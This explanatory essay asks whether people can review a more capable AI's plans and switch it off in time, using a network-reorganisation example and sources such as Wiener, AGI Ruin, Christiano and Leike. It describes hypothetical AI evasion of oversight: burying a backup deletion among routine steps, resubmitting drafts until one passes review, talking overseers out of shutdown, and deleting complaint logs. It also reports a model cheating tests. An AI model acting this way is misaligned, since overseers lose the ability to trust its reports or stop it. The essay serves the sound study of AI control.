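# Whether people can judge the dangers of a more capable AI's plans, and what this means for switching it off

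## What does it mean to rely on human review and an off switch?

Human review and the off switch are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. In human review, a person approves or rejects what the system proposes to do before it acts. With an off switch, the system goes ahead and a person stops it if it misbehaves. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) counts the ability to turn a system off among the primary tools against the risks of a misbehaving one. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) notes that "Can't we just switch it off?" is a common reply to people who worry about AI, and that leading companies have voluntarily committed to build "kill switches" into their models. Both safeguards are only as good as the judgement of the person using them, and developers are trying to build systems that know and can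 do more than that person.

### Before and after

Suppose a company with two offices and a few hundred computers wants to reorganise its network. It gives the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The company wants the accounts department's machines on a separate part of the network, its files moved to newer servers, and former employees' logins closed.

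The agent draws up a plan of 140 steps. A plan here means a sequence of actions that an AI system proposes or carries out. "Output" is broader and covers anything the system does that affects the world, whether an action (changing a password) or a message to a person (an email telling the night technician to ignore tonight's alarms). Step 87 of the plan deletes the old backups, and step 112 is the first test of the new ones. Each step looks sensible on its own, but if the new backups are faulty, the company will have no working backup between those steps, and perhaps none afterwards.

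The company can have a reviewer judge whether the plan is dangerous before the agent starts. To spot the danger, she has to read steps 87 and 112 together and know that untested backups can fail. If she spots it, she sends the plan back, which delays the work by an afternoon. Alternatively, the company can let the agent start at once and have an operator watch from a console with the power to halt it. He sees the deletion begin and has to work out what it means before it finishes.

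The operator has an advantage over the reviewer because he can see what the plan's 140 steps are doing, while she has to predict it. A flaw that nobody would spot in the written plan may become obvious at the first failed login. But by the time he sees it, the harm has already started, and stopping halfway can leave the company with a network that works neither in the old way nor in the new. A false alarm, meaning a safe output that a reviewer or a monitor treats as dangerous, therefore tends to do more harm after the plan has started than before. Review, however, requires somebody to read every plan, including the great majority that are harmless, and a company that checks each of the agent's steps by hand loses much of the benefit of using one.

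Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human review and the off switch as a single game between a person and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The action has some value to the person, which may be negative, and switching off counts as zero. In this game, approving a plan and leaving the off switch alone are the same act. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it also removes two difficulties that the operator at the console faces. The person in the game always decides before the action takes effect, and she chooses according to its true value to her. The paper mentions uncertainty about the robot's plans as a complication for later work.

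The agent doesn't need bad aims to cause any of the problems described so far. It may put step 87 before step 112 by mistake, as a human technician might. A misaligned system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also include conflict with the intentions of society more broadly, in a passage of *International AI Safety Report 2026* quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They connect misalignment with loss of control, the hypothetical case in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some thinking it implausible. In the network example, an agent whose real goal had become "finish with no recorded complaints" might delete the logs in which the complaints would appear. The difference between a mistake and misalignment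 matters more to the operator than to the reviewer of a single bad step, because an agent that has only made a mistake has no reason to hide the evidence or interfere with the switch.

Developers also rely on people's judgement earlier, when they train the system. In training by human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. In a common version, raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model over many rounds until its answers score well with the second. A rater's position is much like a reviewer's, but her verdict also affects future plans. If she overlooks step 87 and gives the plan a good mark, the model becomes a little more likely to write plans with that fault.

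### Turing and Wiener

The idea of the off switch is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would follow if machines came to think more intelligently than people. He mentioned in passing that people could perhaps keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His point was that humanity would feel greatly humbled even then, and he did not explain how anyone would know when such a moment had come. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years.

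Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may fail to correct a machine in time because it is faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. He granted that people may well come to understand anything they build sooner or later, but they may do so long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall and reaches for the brake only after the car has hit it.

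Wiener's example was the checkers programs of the day, which used past games to adjust how they weighed positions. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that with such techniques, the designer no longer effectively understands the stages by which the machine reaches its result, or therefore the purpose of many of its moves. This second obstacle is separate from speed, since people could also fail to understand the moves of a slow machine.

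The most useful part of Wiener's article for judging off switches is a medical analogy. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense the position of his limbs. Wiener argued that ataxia can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. Similarly, an operator with the power to stop a machine also needs the information to use it, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also described a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This can happen without superhuman speed if production outpaces the owner's information, so the point also applies to systems that work for weeks on something whose results show up only later.

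Wiener concluded from this that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine after starting it, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. Making sure in advance is the main alternative to what later sections call shutdown-based safety, which relies on people to stop a system once it misbehaves. Wiener still expected that, for a long time at least, the brain would do better than the machine at some level of reasoning, though that level might keep moving upwards.

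### Five conditions for shutdown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned Turing's aside into a research question: how hard is it, in fact, to switch off a misbehaving system? It helps to list what has to go right. For a shutdown to prevent serious harm,

1. someone recognises the danger;
2. someone with the authority to stop the system decides to do so;
3. this happens before the harm is irreversible;
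4. the order reaches every running part of the system;
5. the system does not prevent the shutdown.

Wiener's ataxic patient fails the first condition. In the company's case, the deletion of the backups appears in a log among thousands of lines about files that the agent is right to delete. Somebody has to find that line and see what is wrong with it. The central dispute about human review is whether people can do this at all with the plans of a system more capable than they are, and the same dispute applies to the off switch.

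People who recognise a danger may still be unable or unwilling to stop it. The night technician may see the deletion but lack permission to halt a project that the head of IT has approved. The head of IT, woken at three in the morning, has to weigh a suspicion against the certainty that halting the project will leave the network down at opening time. If the agent replies that the old backups are redundant, the head of IT needs a way to check this without asking the agent again. Hastings-Woodhouse finds it disturbingly plausible that future systems will talk their overseers out of switching them off. Even without being persuaded, overseers could leave a system running because they are reluctant to interrupt expensive work.

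The third condition is that the others are met in time, and how much time there is depends on the harm. If the agent wrongly closes a login, someone can reopen it days later. If it has copied customer records to an outside server, halting it a minute later doesn't undo the leak. The company can extend the deadline for some harms, for instance by keeping a copy of its files that the agent has no permission to delete. This is a large part of the case for relying on shutdown, because people don't have to notice a mistake right away if they can still undo it later.

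As for the fourth, "the agent" may by now include jobs running on thirty servers, others scheduled for the weekend and a second agent doing part of the work. Closing the window on the operator's screen stops none of these. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, says that scientists consider autonomous systems particularly risky because they make it hard for people to intervene and limit the damage.

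The fifth condition can fail because a system tries to stay on, and there are arguments that a system with almost any goal would have some reason to do so. But a system can also prevent its own shutdown by accident. The company has asked this agent to rearrange the network that carries the halt command, and a new firewall rule meant to separate the accounts department could also cut the operator's console off from the servers.

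Only the first two conditions are entirely matters of human judgement. The fourth and fifth are mostly engineering matters, and engineers can test them in advance by pressing the button and checking what still runs, although a test on a cooperative system is weak evidence about an uncooperative one. Review before the agent acts has fewer conditions. The reviewer must recognise the danger and reject the plan, and the agent must wait for her verdict and carry out only the plan she saw. The only time pressure on her comes from the company's wish to proceed.

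### How the five steps combine

All five conditions must hold, so fairly good odds at each can leave poor odds overall. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time and that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five succeed is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. The figure of 90% is an invention for the sake of the sum, not a measurement. To bring the whole chain up to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The sum also gives each step a single chance, whereas a real operator who misses the first warning may catch the second, if there is time for a second.

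The steps are probably not independent. One reason, from Wiener's argument, is that a fast agent can make several of them fail together. If it makes a thousand changes a minute, the log is too long to read, the deadline passes before the head of IT is ready, and jobs have spread to more servers than anyone has listed. Dependence can raise or lower the chance that all five steps succeed. That chance would be 90% if every step failed in the same tenth of incidents, and 50% if each failed in a different tenth.

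Failures with a common cause, such as speed, tend to happen in the same incidents. This raises shutdown's average success rate, but shutdown can still fail in most of the fast incidents. Suppose four in five incidents are slow, with each step succeeding 98% of the time, and the rest are fast, with each step succeeding only 58% of the time. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average, and shutdown works about 74% of the time, up from 59% in the first calculation. But it works in 90% of slow incidents and fewer than 7% of fast ones. A company that rehearsed shutdown only on slow incidents would find every step nearly perfect and learn very little about the fast ones, which it has more reason to fear.

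The same caution applies to using review and the off switch together, as a careful company would. If the reviewer's catch rate (the share of dangerous plans that she recognises as dangerous) is 90%, and shutdown succeeds 59% of the time with the plans she misses, about 4 dangerous plans in 100 end in harm. Using both is then much safer than using either alone. This figure is right only if the operator is as likely as usual to recognise a danger that the reviewer missed. Sometimes he will be, because he can see effects that she had to imagine. But if she missed the plan because nobody at the company knows enough to see what is wrong with it, he may never reach for the switch, and then the figure is nearer 10 in 100.

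## Why might people be unable to tell that a plan or a message is dangerous?

The reviewer of the network plan may miss the danger in step 87 because nobody at the company knows enough to see it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, argues that anyone who reviews the plans of a system more capable than people would usually be in her position. He makes the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty difficulties published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means, roughly, a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Items 28 to 31 and item 36 concern human review, and they amount to four premises:

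1. The system searches options that people do not consider.
2. Its outputs take effect through a world that people only partly understand.
3. A plan worth having from such a system uses facts that people lack.
4. A system that wants approval can choose outputs that look safe.

If all four hold, a person cannot tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

### The four premises

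The agent may have compared ten thousand ways of reorganising the network before it settled on its 140 steps. The reviewer sees only the chosen plan, and doesn't know which alternatives the agent rejected or why. The plan's effects also depend on servers, suppliers and colleagues whose behaviour she knows only in part. Perhaps a payroll script that a former employee wrote years ago still fetches its data from one of the old servers. The plan doesn't mention the script, so she couldn't find out about it by reading the plan, however carefully.

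The argument depends more on the third premise. Yudkowsky reasons that if people could not have made a plan themselves, it must rely on something they didn't know, even if only that its steps lead to its result, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything it will do. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical regularities they don't know about.

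This is less convincing for everyday work. The company may want an agent simply because its technicians are busy, and a plan can be worth having even if they could have worked it out themselves in a month. Yudkowsky, however, is talking about a plan powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI, and he claims that people could not check any output capable of that.

Under the fourth premise, a system that understands its situation can choose what to show people based on how it will affect them, and can even hide how capable it is. For example, an agent that wanted to delete the old backups could split the deletion into five steps with routine names and place them among forty harmless ones.

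With messages, the part of the world that people understand poorly is the reader. Yudkowsky cites optical illusions, hypnosis and the afterimages left by strong stimuli as examples of how little people understand about the brain. He expects a much more intelligent system to find ways of influencing people that they wouldn't understand even if they saw the strategy. A simpler problem is that a message starts to affect the reviewer while she is reading it. If an email would persuade her to approve the plan, she can't safely find that out by reading it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, is very confident that a system much smarter than people could get them to do what it wants once they read its text, but he deliberately withholds his reasons, so his agreement adds little to the argument. Researchers can measure how well AI systems persuade people in practice, and a later section reports what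 they have found.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on each item. The large option space (item 28) and the human weaknesses that make containment difficult (item 36) were among the items with the most agreement. The eight disagreed about item 30, on the power of plans that people can check. One rejected it, arguing that verification is easier than generation, a claim that the next section examines. Another mostly accepted item 29, on consequences, but thought that people might be able to judge an output by evaluating the reasoning behind it. Eight people at one company are a small sample. They also noted that they often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much risk followed from it.

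### Honest systems

Only the fourth premise requires a misaligned system. An honest agent also searches options that the reviewer hasn't thought of, acts through the same partly understood network, and may use facts she doesn't have, so she can still approve a plan that goes badly wrong. But she can ask it questions and believe the answers. If she asks whether the company will at any point be without a working backup, an honest agent that knows about the gap between steps 87 and 112 will tell her. She can still miss dangers that the agent has also missed, such as the payroll script, and dangers that she doesn't think to ask about and it doesn't think to mention.

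Honesty also doesn't stop people who want to cause harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it will confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. To deal with this danger, a reviewer has to ask what the customer wants a design for, as well as check that it does what the customer asked for.

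The fourth premise doesn't require deliberate deception, though. Training passes raters' errors on to the model, and Yudkowsky stresses in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* that these errors are systematic. If raters regularly give higher marks to plans that look tidy, the model learns to write tidy-looking plans, including some whose tidiness hides a fault. Such a model's goal, if it has one, differs from what its developers intended, but the model need not have anything like a wish to fool them. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the errors that remain.

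### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People can know much about where a system's plans will lead without being able to follow the plans. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers had built a better player than themselves, so they could not predict exactly where it would move, but they still knew that it would try to win. As such a program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even as they become less sure of its next move.

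Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work largely about AI safety, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He had tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that no one could write it. The entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

It also describes RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win the game. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should conclude that Deep Blue has probably seen something good that he missed, and that he is in more trouble than he thought. If RandomBlue makes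 the same move, he can expect to win sooner.

A reviewer who finds a strange step in an AI's plan is in a similar position to Deep Blue's opponent, except that the opponent knows Deep Blue's goal. If the reviewer trusts the AI's skill, the step suggests that it has found something she missed. Depending on the AI's goal, this could be a clever shortcut or a way to evade her oversight. Someone who was sure of the goal could approve plans without understanding them, as patients do with surgeons. But if the fourth premise is right, a capable AI's outputs are poor evidence of its goal.

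Vingean uncertainty doesn't by itself show that the reviewer will misjudge the plan, because she can read the plan and doesn't need to predict it. A related idea that is closer to her problem comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say sharply what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable in its play, but the novice still knows that it won't knock the board over. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a fuller text of the same entry, adds that a system can be uncontainable while being less capable than people overall, if it searches a part of a rich domain that they handle badly. The first premise can therefore hold for fairly weak systems.

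A strongly uncontainable agent uses facts that people don't know, so they could neither predict its strategy nor recognise that it would work, even if they saw it in full. *Strong uncontainability*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets a version of the air conditioner example in the tenth century. People then could have suggested cooling a living room by diverting a stream through it, but they wouldn't have recognised the blueprint of an air conditioner as a solution until somebody told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

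The entry also gives reasons for and against expecting AI systems to be like this. Human psychology is complicated and has surprised people before. People in the tenth century couldn't anticipate the twentieth, even though the species hadn't changed, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the real laws of nature. But people understand some domains well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The third premise is therefore much stronger for a plan that works through markets or people's minds than for one that works entirely through well-understood chemistry.

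### What happens to approved plans

As an invented example, suppose an agent submits 10,000 plans, 100 of which are dangerous, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the safe ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous plans, they approve the other 10 along with 9,405 safe ones, so about 1 in 1,000 approved plans is dangerous. If the agent instead chooses dangerous plans that look safe, and reviewers catch only 20% of them, they approve 80 dangerous plans.

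| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans approved | 10 | 80 |
| Safe plans approved | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Dangerous plans per 1,000 approved | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| All plans rejected | 585 | 515 |

Without any review, 10 in 1,000 plans would be dangerous, so reviewers who catch 20% of the dangerous ones achieve very little. If the company carries out 100 approved plans, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from about 10% to about 57%.

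The company would also find it hard to notice that anything had changed. Reviewers still reject between 5% and 6% of all plans. The small fall in rejections might persuade a manager that the agent's work was improving. The company could test its reviewers by planting faulty plans among the real ones, but this would measure only how well they catch faults the testers thought of.

A little selection can cut the share of dangerous plans that reviewers catch from 90% to about 20%. Suppose the agent writes 15 dangerous drafts of the same plan and can predict the reviewers' verdict on each. If the drafts are independent, the chance that reviewers would catch all of them is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the agent submits a draft that passes. The assumptions of independence and perfect prediction favour the agent, but the drafts are, on average, no harder to catch than the plans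 of which reviewers caught 90%. A developer who keeps retraining a model until reviewers stop objecting may be selecting in much the same way by accident.

### Systems that only answer questions

A possible safeguard is to let a capable AI make plans but give it no means of carrying them out. One such system is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

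Once people follow an oracle's answer, it has the same effect as an action. Suppose the company asks an oracle how to reorganise its network. The oracle answers with the same 140 steps, the technicians type them in, and this deletes the old backups, just as it would have if an agent had run the commands. The same is true when people run code or build designs that an oracle provides.

Having technicians carry out the plan does help, because they work slowly and can stop at step 86, and the oracle can't improvise when something unexpected happens. But these advantages shrink as people get used to following its advice. One of the DeepMind researchers thought a text-only system advising many people who tend to defer to it could probably take over if they weren't careful.

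An oracle may also have an incentive to manipulate the people who read its answers, for instance so that they give it more freedom. Armstrong later worked on two designs that remove this incentive. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, a device decides at random whether anybody will see the answer. Suppose the company asks how many support calls it will receive next month. In one case out of twenty, the device seals the answer so that nobody reads it, and a program later scores it against the real number. In the other nineteen, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Manipulating readers therefore can't raise the score, so an oracle that is built only to maximize its score will answer as if nobody were going to read it.

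The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much an answer can contain. If people list eight options and the oracle can only name one, its answer carries three bits of information, which leaves hardly any room for persuasion or a hidden plan.

Both designs weaken the fourth premise, but they also make the system considerably less useful. The counterfactual oracle can forecast next month's calls, but it forecasts a month in which nobody has read the forecast. If the company hires more staff because of the forecast, the real month may turn out differently. The design is also hard to apply to a request for a network plan, because an unread plan produces no result to score. With the low-bandwidth oracle, people have to think of the options themselves, so they don't get plans that they could never have thought of. They also still have to foresee what will happen when they act on the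 answer. Both designs also assume that the system really is pursuing its score, which developers would have to establish separately.

In *Re: Passive AI*, an earlier message to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom defended oracles by comparing them with AIs that act on the world directly. Someone who asks an oracle wise questions could use the answers to make later steps safer. Someone unwise might ask dangerous questions, but would otherwise presumably have built an unsafe AI that acts directly. The comparison is fair, though it depends on people finding questions that are both safe and useful. Arbital's *Oracle* gives an example of how hard this could be. It says people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but that there is no apparent way to use that ability to save the world.

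### Foresight and recognition

Yudkowsky's premises make a good case that people can't foresee everything a capable system's plan will do. But a reviewer can't foresee everything a human technician's plan will do either, and she still catches mistakes. She needs only one good reason to reject a plan. Deleting the old backups before testing the new ones is dangerous whatever else the plan does, and she can see this without knowing about the payroll script or why the agent prefers this order.

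Many kinds of harm require steps that people can recognise. Somebody who wants to steal customer records, for example, has to copy them somewhere. The company can forbid any plan that sends records outside, creates new administrator accounts or touches the halt command, and it can enforce this without understanding the rest of the plan. A more capable system might find a way to cause harm without any of the forbidden steps. How likely this is depends on how well people know the domain.

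Item 29 is the claim that people can't certify that an output's consequences will be good. Certifying this is much harder than spotting some of the dangerous outputs, so item 29 can be true even if reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones. The premises give a reason to expect the catch rate to fall as systems become more capable, and to fall further if those systems select outputs that people will approve. It would take experiments to find out how far and how fast it would fall.

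The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to support the argument mathematically. He lists the unpredictability of AI among several impossibility results in AI safety, and treats "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for it. He relates it to Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program, but not one that is right about many programs and answers "don't know" about the others.

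### Rejecting what nobody understands

A reviewer can do the same, and treat "don't know" as a reason to reject. This is probably the best reply to the air conditioner example. People in the thirteenth century wouldn't have understood the design, but they would have known that they didn't understand it, and could have refused to switch the machine on or asked for an explanation. A strategy is strongly uncontainable only until people learn the background facts, and some of those facts are easy to test. For example, people can check that a gas cools as it expands by trying it with a small amount. If the system is misaligned, however, the reviewer has to judge its explanation too.

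The rule only works when the reviewer notices that she doesn't understand something. Step 87 looks ordinary, so she may approve it. Suppose that, under the new rule, she rejects 60% of safe plans instead of 5%. If nearly all the dangerous plans contain something she can't follow, her catch rate might rise to 98%. She then approves 2 dangerous plans and 3,960 safe ones, or about 1 dangerous plan in 2,000. But if the agent writes its dangerous plans to look familiar, she may reject only 60% of those as well. She then approves 40 dangerous plans and the same 3,960 safe ones, which is 1 in 100, the same share as with no review at all. The company carries out fewer dangerous plans than before, but only because it carries out fewer plans overall.

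A reviewer who rejects every plan she can't follow will also reject some safe plans, likely including the most valuable ones. If a company wants a system more capable than its staff so that it can use knowledge they don't have, this rule blocks the plans that use that knowledge until somebody has learned enough to follow them. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives a sponge as an example of something very safe. He worries more about competition, because a developer who uses only weak or fully understood systems does nothing to stop a less careful one from building something dangerous six months later.

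The DeepMind researchers disagreed about this. Some thought that fairly narrow systems could help people to cooperate, or that people could get through the dangerous period with technical solutions that need little general-purpose agency. One thought that an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. If they are right, people could reject many plans they don't understand and still get through that period. But rejecting plans would still cause delays. A company that turns down six safe plans in ten will see a less careful rival finish its network first, and each time the rival's plans turn out fine, the company's managers will have another reason to relax the rule.

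## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

One of the DeepMind researchers rejected Yudkowsky's claim about powerful plans, arguing that verification is easier than generation. If so, people could safely use plans they couldn't have made themselves. For example, a reviewer who couldn't reorganise a network herself might still tell a good reorganisation from a bad one.

### Factoring and the class NP

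To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, someone can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, gives 97. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. The person checking doesn't need to know where the answer came from, so the check works even if the source is unreliable or hostile. Cook argues that the unreliability of generative AI therefore matters less where checking is far easier than generating.

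Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One such question is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", and 83 proves that the answer is yes. P, a class within NP, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it. Nobody has proved this, or that factoring is one of the hard cases.

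NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it can't show that answers in general are easy to check. The definition requires a short proof only for "yes", and for many questions in NP, nobody knows of a short proof for "no". This difference matters when someone asks whether the network plan contains a dangerous combination of steps. A colleague who has found steps 87 and 112 can point to them, and the reviewer will see the gap in the backups at once. But the colleague can't show her that the plan contains no danger at all by pointing to a few steps.

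### The argument from experience

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training by human feedback, argues from experience rather than computer science. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a physicist who would never have thought of general relativity can check that it predicts the orbit of Mercury, and an engineer can measure the speed of a chip she couldn't have designed.

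Christiano states most of his disagreements without argument, and he says this one isn't part of his central hopes for making AI safe. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful misaligned systems were already running. He objects to one step of the argument for danger and accepts much of the rest.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives several examples of judging being easier than doing in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they couldn't play in, buyers can compare phones that they couldn't build, and employers can judge staff in much less time than the staff spend working. His most precise example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least about 1,000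 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When the organisers gave the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because they missed the same mistake. The reviewers do seem to detect real differences in quality in a small fraction of the time it took to write the papers, but that falls far short of reliably catching a serious flaw.

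Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether someone else's signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without a laboratory, so many of the products on sale are poor or contaminated. He admits that his examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he points out that if people couldn't evaluate such research, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else either. This is a good reply to someone who would trust human researchers but not AI ones, but a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about both.

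### Easier and easy enough

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from problems that computer scientists selected for being easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops. But no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

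A reviewer, however, doesn't have to judge every program. If she can't tell whether the agent's program halts, she can ask for a simpler one. This works well with an honest agent, but a dishonest one could write a program that seems obvious to halt when it doesn't. She may then need somebody else to find the trick, though once they show her, she can usually confirm it much faster than they found it. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to debate or criticise one another's work in front of a human judge.

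In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Christiano's underlying view is that checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan that checking is easier than making. Checking can be much easier than making and still take a long time. By Leike's figures, writing a NeurIPS paper takes about 83 times as long as reviewing it. If the same ratio held for a plan that would take a person a century of working time to make, or about 200,000 hours, checking it would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one reviewer. Several reviewers could share the work, but a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it. Checking could easily take a larger share of the time for a plan that draws on a field the reviewers first have to learn.

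The ratio also depends on whether the author is trying to deceive the reviewer. Leike concedes that outputs made to fool people may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, a developer can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to make a model misbehave) by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible could read the training code carefully and still approve it.

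### Correct, effective and harmless

Whether a result is correct, whether a plan will work, and whether the plan will do harm are separate questions, and the argument that checking is easy is much stronger for some of them than for others.

A factoring problem states everything that a correct answer must satisfy. Much software comes close to this, because the customer can describe what the program should do and write tests for it. But tests check only a sample of what the customer wants. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests passed could have accepted programs that didn't do the job.

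To check that the network plan will work, the reviewer has to know what success looks like and also either predict what the servers will do or try the plan out. Most of the everyday examples of easy checking rely on trying things out, as when the engineer runs the chip or the buyer uses the phone. Leike leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. If she suspects that the code contains something malicious, she can't safely run it, and rewriting it herself might be less work than checking it. The company can partly solve this problem by trying the plan on a copy of the network, but the trial will cover only the machines and events that the copy reproduces.

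Checking for harmful side effects is harder still, because there is no complete specification to check against. The company can list the harms it wants to avoid, such as lost files, leaked customer records and a network that is down at opening time. But nobody remembers the old payroll script, so the list doesn't mention it. If the plan moves the files the script depends on, it can pass every check and still leave the staff unpaid. A longer list would help, but nobody can write down everything people care about or everything a plan might affect.

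Human technicians' plans also have unlisted side effects, which companies manage by changing one office at a time, keeping copies of what they replace and limiting what each technician can access. Such limits make the reviewer's task easier because a plan can affect fewer things. If the agent can reach only the accounts department's machines, she can ignore most of the network. But limits are less useful for a plan whose value depends on wide effects, such as one for reorganising a national power grid.

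### What Rice's theorem rules out

A company might hope to hand the whole job to a program that reads any plan and always reports correctly whether it is dangerous. The theory of computation shows that no such program can exist. The proof starts from the halting problem, which Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve:

1. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether any given program halts on any given input.
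2. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D halts, D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D halts.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

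Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete the company's backups. To find out whether some program P halts, someone could write a new program that runs P where it can't touch the backups, then deletes them. The new program deletes the backups exactly when P halts, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether P halts. Since no program can always determine that, the checker can't exist. A similar construction works for every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

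In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a containment program that receives an AI system and its input, and blocks the system if running it would harm people. They assume a superintelligence could run any program, so the containment program would have to be able to judge every program. To give containment its best chance, they also assume that "harming people" has a precise definition. They then consider a program that runs another program, P, and harms people after P finishes, so it is harmful only if P halts. A containment program that never made a mistake would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

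People may still be able to check a given plan. The proof shows that every method fails on some program, but not how many programs it fails on or whether anybody would want to run them. Engineers have proved that particular programs, including flight-control software, are free of whole classes of error. The proof also has little to do with intelligence, because it applies equally to a checker for spreadsheets. It also depends on programs being able to run for any length of time. If the company stops every program after an hour, it can run a program for an hour on an isolated machine to find out whether it would finish.

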